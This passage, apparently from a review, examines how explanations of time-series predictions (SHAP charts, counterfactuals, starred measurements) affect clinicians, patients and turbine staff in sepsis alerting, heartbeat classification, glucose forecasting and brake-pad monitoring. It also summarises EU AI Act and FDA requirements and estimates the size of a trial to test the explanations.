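With highlighting, participants agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with correct ones. The recordings show how this happened, whereas the final answers alone would have shown only the mistakes. Seven participants leaned towards the right answer and then talked themselves out of it. One began to say that a beat was abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found a small spike and a normal slope that supported the model's prediction.

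A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as 73% versus 48%. However, each figure for wrong predictions is based on only four heartbeats, and some may have been easier to judge than others. The similar heartbeats also showed how uncertain the model was. If 30 were of one type and 20 of another, a doctor could compare the two groups and look for a clinical difference. A probability doesn't allow this comparison, so the benefit may have come from seeing the disagreement rather than from examples as such. Participants who did not agree with a wrong prediction had not always spotted the error. They often wanted more information about the patient, which would be sensible in a hospital.

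Domain knowledge affected who could use the editing tool. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the model, but the medical students often could not think of anything to test and said they "didn't know enough". People with no medical training would presumably find this even harder.

When the heartbeats listed as similar looked nothing like the patient's, participants' medical knowledge was not enough for them to work out why. One rare type of heartbeat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the model had too few examples to fill the list with good matches. Participants understood this when the researchers explained it afterwards, so a note on the screen saying how many examples the model had learned from might be enough to explain poor matches.

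### Cardiologists ask for normal ranges and trends

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist about a planned warning system for heart failure. The system will use a skin patch to measure seven substances in the blood continuously. Because the patch was not ready, the researchers trained a model on single laboratory results. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction for one patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a short rule with two conditions that were enough for the model to predict a high risk.

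Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked its colours and bars, which gave them a quick overview. Two preferred the rule, but ten thought it was too simple or said they learned nothing new from it.

Participants also wanted the chart to show each value's normal range and how it had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient at once. That comparison uses the patient's own starting point instead of SHAP's baseline, and it requires a time series. The interviews are therefore indirect evidence about time-series displays, but they suggest that a chart of scores without the underlying trend would omit what these doctors most want to see.

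Six participants initially mistook the three rows of the counterfactual table, each a separate way of lowering the risk, for successive measurements of the patient. This is an easy mistake to make in a system for monitoring patients over time, and it could lead a doctor to believe that a high-risk patient was recovering. A clear label might prevent it. The same mistake is also a risk when showing counterfactuals to patients, who have less experience with medical tables.

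Participants who read the table correctly disagreed about its value. Some saw it as a guide to treatment. Others warned that it could mislead, for example by prompting a transfusion to raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, when that would be the wrong treatment. These participants could reject the suggestion because they knew medicine.

Eight participants wanted more than one type of explanation. A common suggestion was to show the SHAP chart first, with counterfactuals available for doubtful cases. This reverses the order of the staged screen that Schlegel and Keim proposed.

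### Agreement that passes for understanding

Ten of the participants in the heart-failure interviews said the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical view. The chart gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a substance whose level rises when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist said this "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Such agreement may mean that the doctor checked the model's reasoning and found it sound, or that the doctor saw the expected name at the top and did not check further.

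The interviews cannot distinguish between these possibilities because participants never saw an explanation that should have worried them. Two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand. Nine participants answered favourably when asked what the SHAP chart showed about the prediction's accuracy. But SHAP scores contain no information about accuracy, and they add up just as well when the model is badly wrong. Haas and colleagues themselves cite earlier warnings that SHAP can create a false sense of understanding and reinforce what a clinician already believes.

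The copper and pulp interviews raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues write that operators' trust can grow when an explanation features the variables they consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". An explanation that always named those variables, whatever the model had used, could therefore gain operators' trust even though it would be incorrect and would hide the cases in which the model relied on the wrong variables.

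Even a successful test of the model can give false reassurance. In the 2021 heartbeat study, one participant guessed that the model had classified a beat as ventricular, meaning that it started in the heart's lower chambers, because the beat was narrow. The participant stretched the trace, the result moved towards "normal" as expected, and the participant became more confident in the original prediction. This participant was right about how the model behaved and would have done well in a forward simulation of that beat. But ventricular beats usually have a broad main spike, as another participant pointed out. If the model uses narrowness as evidence of a ventricular beat, the test had exposed a fault in the model.

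Researchers could check for this in an interview by including a wrong but plausible explanation, such as another patient's SHAP chart with the same substance at the top. If cardiologists were just as satisfied with it, their satisfaction with the real chart would mean little. The wrong chart would serve the same purpose as the empty explanations in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment.

### Patients reading forecasts of their own blood glucose

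People with diabetes who measure their own glucose usually lack medical training but know their own case. Most research with them is about the forecasts and seldom includes an explanation of the model.

*Personal Health Oracle* (2019) describes GlucOracle, a phone app that uses a person's own records to forecast their blood glucose after a meal. The researchers who built it tried it with two groups of people with type 2 diabetes. One group came from an online community whose members knew a lot about diabetes and were comfortable with technology, and the other came from a poor community where many people had low literacy and little experience with apps. Both groups found the forecasts useful for adjusting their current meal and planning later ones.

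This suggests that people can find a use for a forecast of their own data without medical training or much schooling. They can also learn from the task by measuring their glucose after the meal and comparing the result with the forecast. But they did not necessarily understand why the forecast was high or choose better meals because of it. The researchers still had questions about when to show forecasts, in what form, and what they should focus on.

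Some researchers later turned a model's output into advice. *From Reflection to Action* (2021) presents GlucoGoalie, which combines machine learning with expert rules to suggest personal nutrition goals. In a controlled experiment, people with type 2 diabetes found the suggestions understandable and actionable. Experts had already supplied much of the interpretation, as they had for the coloured heart traces that lay people learned to read.

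Glucose forecasts can be riskier for people with type 1 diabetes, who depend on insulin. Someone who sees a forecast of high glucose may inject more, and if the forecast is wrong, their glucose could fall dangerously low. *It's like a glimpse into the future* (Barth, Bernard and Huang, 2024) identifies uncertainty and interpretation as two obstacles to using such forecasts in daily decisions. According to the University of Zurich's *Blood Glucose Prediction* project page, 15 people with type 1 diabetes lived with simulated forecasts for five days and gave two interviews, in which emotion and trust were important themes. Simulations let researchers safely study how people might use forecasts day to day, but they cannot show whether people would notice that a real model was unreliable.

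Noticing errors matters even with an accurate app. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* (2020) reports that 97.49% of 6.9 million one-hour forecasts were clinically acceptable. At that level of accuracy, an app that makes a forecast every five minutes would make about seven unacceptable ones a day, out of 288. People who used the app more often controlled their glucose better, but this may be because people who take more care of their health also open such an app more often. *Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management* (Imrisek, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined whether seeing forecasts in another app changed how often people recorded their glucose and how well they controlled it, but neither outcome measures what people understood.

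Patients know their own case but can still find their data hard to read. In interviews for *Users’ acceptability of a mobile application for persons with type 2 diabetes* (2019), some people said that curves of their past glucose helped them see more quickly what they had done wrong. Others could not find a pattern and grew tired of always looking for explanations in their food and activity. The app made no forecasts. An attribution display might have helped these people by pointing to a likely meal, or it might equally have given them one more thing to interpret.

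Patients tend to report that they understand explanations about as well as professionals do. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) presents a diabetes-risk dashboard with five visual parts. Depending on the part, 51% to 65% of patients found it very easy to understand, compared with 47% to 64% of healthcare professionals. The dashboard did not explain a time series, and the ratings measure only how easy people thought it was to understand. In the experiments with lay readers, such impressions did not reliably reflect what people had learned.

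Language models now make it easy to write explanations for patients. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a system that explains automatic insulin decisions in ordinary language. Experts judged more than 90% of its explanations to be consistent with the sensor data and with good practice in diabetes education. The researchers also write that such guidance deepens patients' understanding and reduces their anxiety, but experts' approval is not evidence for either. Experts can check whether an explanation is accurate, but only a test with patients would show whether they understand it and would question an inaccurate one.

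## Deployed monitoring systems: what they show, to whom, and under which rules

In a working monitoring system, alarms arrive while users are busy with something else, whereas participants in interviews and experiments usually study one case at a time. Most of the alarms may be false, and users have to decide quickly which ones deserve attention. An explanation is useful if it makes that decision faster or more accurate.

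### Eight real events among 58 alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 time windows, such as hours of patient data, and 10 of them hold a real event. The alarm catches 80% of the events, which is 8, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 windows, which is about 50. The reader therefore hears about 58 alarms, of which 8 are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

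where *p* is the share of windows with an event, *s* the share of events that the alarm catches and *f* the share of uneventful windows that it flags. Here the result is 14%. If the model caught all ten events, the figure would rise only to 17%. If it flagged 1% of uneventful windows instead of 5%, the figure would rise to 45%, because the false alarms would fall from 50 to 10.

At two minutes each, 58 alarms take almost two hours to check. Suppose an explanation lets the reader dismiss 30 of the false alarms at a glance, but also leads the reader to dismiss one of the real ones. The reader then investigates 27 alarms and finds 7 events. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the missed event does and what else the reader could do with the hour saved. An explanation that only made every alarm more convincing would save no time. Explanations attached to alarms also can't help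 with the two events that didn't set off an alarm. The theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that how well the reader sorts real alarms from false ones also depends on what the reader already knows about the patient or machine.

### TREWS: a list of measurements with stars

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff treating the patient. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page that staff see, which lists the measurements the model uses, with their values, and puts a star beside the most important ones. The doctor then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives.

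The developers assigned the stars by replacing each value with the population average and recording how much the predicted risk changed. They ranked the measurements by the size of that change, regardless of direction, so a star could mark a value that lowered the risk. The page shows no scores, so a doctor has to use medical knowledge to work out what a starred heart rate of 88 contributes to the case for sepsis.

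Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. None fully understood the model. Some wrongly assumed it compared each measurement with a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had. They did not think understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at the importance markings. They trusted the system because they had watched it work, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they could question the developers. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to the doctor's own patients.

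These are opinions from one hospital where staff liked the system. Clinicians' ratings of explanations predicted their behaviour poorly in the sepsis experiments of Nagendran and colleagues, so the stars may have influenced decisions either more or less than the interviewees believed. Still, the interviews show that busy clinicians can adopt an alert without studying its explanation.

The timing of the alerts may have mattered more. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. By then the doctor could examine the patient and see whether the alert made sense. Henry and colleagues think this probably increased trust. The alert comes later, but the doctor has evidence from outside the model, which an attribution cannot provide.

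Over two years in five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which Medical Device Network identifies as part of the TREWS platform. Its screen summarises clinical factors "potentially contributing" to a flag. The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its decision, covers 7,732 hospital visits, 233 of them with sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset and raised no flag in 89.5% of the other visits. Of its 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. The company did not meet its target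 of showing with 95% confidence that the device caught more than 80% of cases, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole.

The 38% and 11.7% figures were measured differently, so they do not show that the newer product is three times worse. For TREWS, the clinicians who received the alert judged whether it was right, and the alert may have influenced some of them. For the cleared device, doctors reviewed the records afterwards. The company also counted every flag separately, so one patient without sepsis could account for several false flags. A flag on a patient with sepsis counted as false if it came too far from the onset.

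### Sepsis Watch: a nurse's phone call instead of an explanation

Duke University Hospital used people to solve the sorting problem. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, its system, Sepsis Watch, started in the hospital's emergency department in November 2018 and at two other Duke hospitals in June 2019. The system's neural network estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history.

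The team that built the sepsis network made no deliberate effort to explain its output. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, so it is unclear what a correct explanation would look like. US regulations also promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause.

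Sepsis Watch shows its predictions to specialised nurses instead of sending them directly to doctors. The team chose this design because the hospital's earlier sepsis alert had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. The nurses see every emergency patient as a coloured card on a tablet. A red card means a risk score above 60%, and 20% of the flags at that threshold were correct. The nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat.

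The team tried to build trust in the model without explaining its predictions. They developed it on local records, ran it silently for three months before launch, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, inspired by medicine labels. It gives the model's purpose and accuracy, warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that high scores come without explanations.

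For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses spoke well of the model's accuracy. The doctors trusted it less, pointed to cases it had missed and found the calls disruptive, especially those that told them nothing new. Several doctors wanted feedback on cases the model had caught and they had missed.

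The nurses had received extensive in-person training, used the application themselves and saw data on its success. The doctors had heard about it at faculty meetings and by email, never saw the screen and were the ones being interrupted. Any of these differences could explain why the doctors trusted the system less, so the gap is not clear evidence that greater medical knowledge makes people harder to convince. Four of the 15 interviewees had also helped to design the system.

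The interviews don't clearly support doing without explanations, either. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid. Nurses were uncomfortable when a patient had a high score but little information on record, and they often waited for more information before calling. Showing what had raised the score might have shortened that wait, but nobody tested this.

One doctor had partly worked out from experience what triggered calls from Sepsis Watch, having noticed that one came within about an hour whenever the doctor ordered blood cultures. If the doctor was right, some alarms repeated a suspicion that the doctor already had. An attribution display with "blood culture ordered" at the top would have shown all users this link in the first week.

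The problem extends beyond Duke. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, discusses a widely used sepsis model from the electronic health record supplier Epic. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

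### Better outcomes, but no test of the explanation

Some sepsis alerts have come with better care. The evidence for this is uneven, and none of it separates the explanation from the alert.

For TREWS, Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among patients whose alert waited longer. The study was observational, so patients whose alerts got a fast response may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Every clinician had access to the starred list, so the study cannot show whether the stars helped.

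The Model Facts sheet for Sepsis Watch attributes better compliance with recommended sepsis treatment to the nurses' workflow. The registered study, Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, enrolled 32,003 patients in a single group, with none assigned to care without the system. A change over time could therefore be due to the model, the nurses, the publicity about sepsis or something unrelated. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that the initiative alone had increased vigilance.

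*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared two emergency departments before and after the introduction of another alert. In-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with the recommended treatment rose by 5.0 points. Nurses reported passing on the concern to a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The alert could plausibly have improved survival by prompting nurses to talk to doctors.

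Randomised evidence is rarer. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only 3 of 11 studies of emergency alerts measured what happened to patients or their care. The one randomised trial among them, from Thailand, compared an alert with no alert. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

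The 2026 commentary contrasts TREWS with the Epic model, whose alerts staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the time in 2023. It lists differences in training data, sepsis definition, setting and institutional support, and identifies the early involvement of clinicians as a major factor in TREWS's better record. That interpretation is reasonable, but the two cases differ in too many ways to confirm it.

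Researchers routinely attach explanations to sepsis models. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies that predicted death or other outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Sixty-four included an explanation, most often SHAP. Only 27 tested the model on data from elsewhere, and only 3 evaluated it prospectively. The explanations usually ranked measurements, such as age and lactate (a blood substance that rises when tissues lack oxygen), by how much they matter across all patients. Such a ranking is the same for every patient, so it cannot help anyone tell one alarm from another. Few studies connected an explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or anything clinicians did.

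The review excluded models that only detect the onset of sepsis, so it does not directly describe products like TREWS. It does show how much more often researchers produce explanations than test their use.

### Why did the turbine's forecast change?

Wind-turbine staff asked for a kind of explanation that the sepsis systems do not provide. A worn brake pad can stop a turbine, but sending technicians up to inspect it is expensive and potentially dangerous. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes work with ScottishPower Renewables on a model that predicts brake-pad failure from about 1,400 inputs, including temperatures and vibration.

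Three groups handle a warning. A monitoring team, whose members know both turbines and data science, notices the problem and writes a summary. An operations and maintenance team, which knows little about machine learning, reads the summary and decides what to do. Staff at the wind farm then inspect the turbine. Zytek and colleagues call the monitoring team a "bridge". They tuned the displays with this team because the final users had little time and could not easily say which explanations would help them.

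In a master's thesis on the same project, *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) reports that the operations team wanted to know what in the data caused a forecast to change, for example when a model drastically revised its prediction over a weekend. The staff wanted to compare a turbine with itself a few days earlier, whereas an ordinary attribution compares it with an average turbine.

Wang's display subtracts one attribution from another. If the scores are additive and the model and baseline stay the same, the changes in the scores sum to the change in the prediction:

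$$f(x_{\text{later}}) - f(x_{\text{earlier}}) = \sum_i \bigl(\phi_i^{\text{later}} - \phi_i^{\text{earlier}}\bigr)$$

For example, in the invented oxygen model, the patient's three latest readings five minutes ago were 97, 97 and 95, and the risk score was 2.0. The three latest readings are now 97, 95 and 92, and the score is 3.9.

| Reading | Contribution five minutes ago | Contribution now | Change |
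|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five minutes before | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Latest | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.9 | +1.9 |

In a linear model like this one, the change in an input's contribution is its weight times the change in its value, so the baseline doesn't affect it. A patient with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is always 92% would have a high score, but the display would show no change. In more complicated models, the baseline can affect how the change in score is divided among inputs that interact.

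In one example from the thesis, the model gave a turbine an 82.7% chance of normal operation on 10 January 2020 and an 88.2% chance on 30 January. The screen lists the inputs whose contributions changed most, with their old and new values side by side. A reader can then see whether an input's contribution changed because its value did. If the value stayed the same, the contribution must have changed because of something else.

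Some changes in a forecast come from a change of model rather than from the turbine. Wang trained separate models for different forecast horizons, from the same day to 30 days ahead. Suppose staff track the predicted risk for 22 February. The forecast made on 23 January comes from the 30-day model, and the one made on 12 February comes from the 10-day model. If the risk rises in between, the cause may be new sensor data or a difference between the two models. Subtracting one forecast from the other shows the effect of new data clearly only when the same model made both, so a display that mixes models should make this clear to the reader.

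There is still no evidence that this display helps. Wang lists evaluating explanations as future work. Zytek and colleagues planned to let the staff use the system for one to three months and compare working indicators with earlier periods. They doubted they could count prevented failures, since only about one brake pad fails a month across all the turbines. They preferred to track the share of warnings the operations team investigates further. This share is practical to measure, but it could rise merely because an explanation makes false warnings more persuasive, so it needs to be interpreted alongside the inspection results.

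### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that an outside body must check. This covers most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Whether a brake-pad forecast counts as a safety component would depend on its intended use.

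Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its "deployers" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations or professionals who use the system, such as a hospital. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. The article does not prescribe attributions or any other explanation method. A document like Duke's Model Facts sheet contains much of the required information.

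Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments with clinicians suggest that the last requirement is hard to meet, since explanations did not clearly protect anyone from bad advice. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding a SHAP chart satisfies it.

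Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, patients and other affected people can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It need not describe the model's calculation, so a doctor's account of why the alarm led to treatment may serve better than a heatmap. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. A patient could invoke it over emergency triage, but not over a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

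The EU AI Act originally applied the duties in Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Under that timetable, neither article would bind the developer of a sepsis alert in December 2026. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter and keeps its original date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so it is debatable whether it has legal force before December 2027. Anyone with a deadline should check the consolidated text of the Act.

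### What US law requires

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support health professionals or give them recommendations. And it must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

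The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Much time-series prediction software fails the condition about signals, because the FDA treats repeated or sequential measurements from a sensor, such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings, as a "pattern". Software that analyses such a pattern is a device, even if it explains its output clearly.

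The quality of the explanation matters more when the software works from ordinary records. The FDA expects the software to give professionals enough information about its inputs, logic and supporting evidence to reach their own judgment. It also considers how urgent the decision is, since a doctor with seconds to act cannot review anything independently, and monitoring alarms often concern such decisions. The 2026 revision relaxes enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the four conditions remain because Congress set them in law.

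Software for patients and their families does not qualify for the exemption, which the law reserves for tools that advise professionals. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its requirements for low-risk products. Because the exemption depends on users' professional status rather than their understanding, software for a newly qualified nurse can qualify, but software for a parent who has managed a child's glucose sensor for ten years cannot.

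The cleared sepsis device belongs to a category that the FDA created for sepsis software, and only licensed health professionals may use it. The company had to test whether users understood the critical tasks, and it concluded that the device was safe and effective for them. The company must also monitor the device's performance after the sale. The published summary gives no figures on whether the list of contributing factors helped anyone tell a real flag from a false one.

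### Design choices and the support for them

Developers who want to reduce false alarms for busy staff can send alerts to a trained intermediary first, as Duke does with nurses and ScottishPower with a monitoring team. The intermediary learns how the system behaves, and the doctor or maintenance manager hears only a summary. However, the nurses' calls still interrupted doctors, who heard the risk category but could not see the screen. The evidence for using an intermediary is weak because nobody has compared it with sending alerts from the same model directly to staff. People who monitor their own glucose at home usually have no intermediary to screen their alerts.

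The evidence for showing units and reference ranges is somewhat better. In the 2020 experiment by Alahmadi and colleagues, colours based on a medical limit helped lay people find dangerous heart traces, and the cardiologists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed asked for normal ranges beside the scores. One row on the turbine screen reads 'The maximum of the "WNAC_Vib3_mean"' and gives a value of −0.0854 with no unit or normal range. A monitoring engineer may recognise this, but a maintenance manager would have to ask what it means. The benefit of ranges on an attribution display is a reasonable inference, because neither the experiment nor the interviews tested them there.

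The best candidate to show first is the recent trend of the few measurements that changed most, alongside the usual range for that person or machine. Clinicians using TREWS had little time for importance markings, control-room operators check their usual sensors anyway, and turbine staff asked about change. Attributions could be available on request, with a warning that they do not identify a cause. Showing them first risks directing attention to the wrong sensor, as the tests on industrial plants showed. The evidence for this order comes from interviews and a few prototypes, and it has not been compared with the alternatives in any deployed system described here.

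The evidence for training is firmer, at least for reading a display. The lay people who did well with Alahmadi's coloured traces and with Ma and colleagues' charts had been taught how to read them. At Duke, the group with more training trusted the system more, but that doesn't show they were more skilled at using it. A short course for a monitoring display should include false alarms and missed events as well as successes, so that readers can learn when to doubt the model.

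The evidence most strongly supports testing what people do with the display instead of asking whether they like it, because ratings have often failed to match performance. A hospital could randomly show some alerts with the explanation and others without, then measure how many real alarms staff acted on, how many false ones they dismissed and how long they took.

The size of such a trial is easy to estimate. Suppose staff act promptly on 70% of real alarms without an explanation, and the designers hope for 80% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

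$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

real alarms, or 580 in total. In the five TREWS hospitals, clinicians confirmed roughly 10,700 alerts in two years, so 580 would arrive in about six weeks. The trial would need to run longer than that, because the same clinicians answer many alerts and their responses are not independent. At one brake-pad failure a month, the turbine operator would wait 48 years, and would do better to replay recorded failures and false warnings to its staff.
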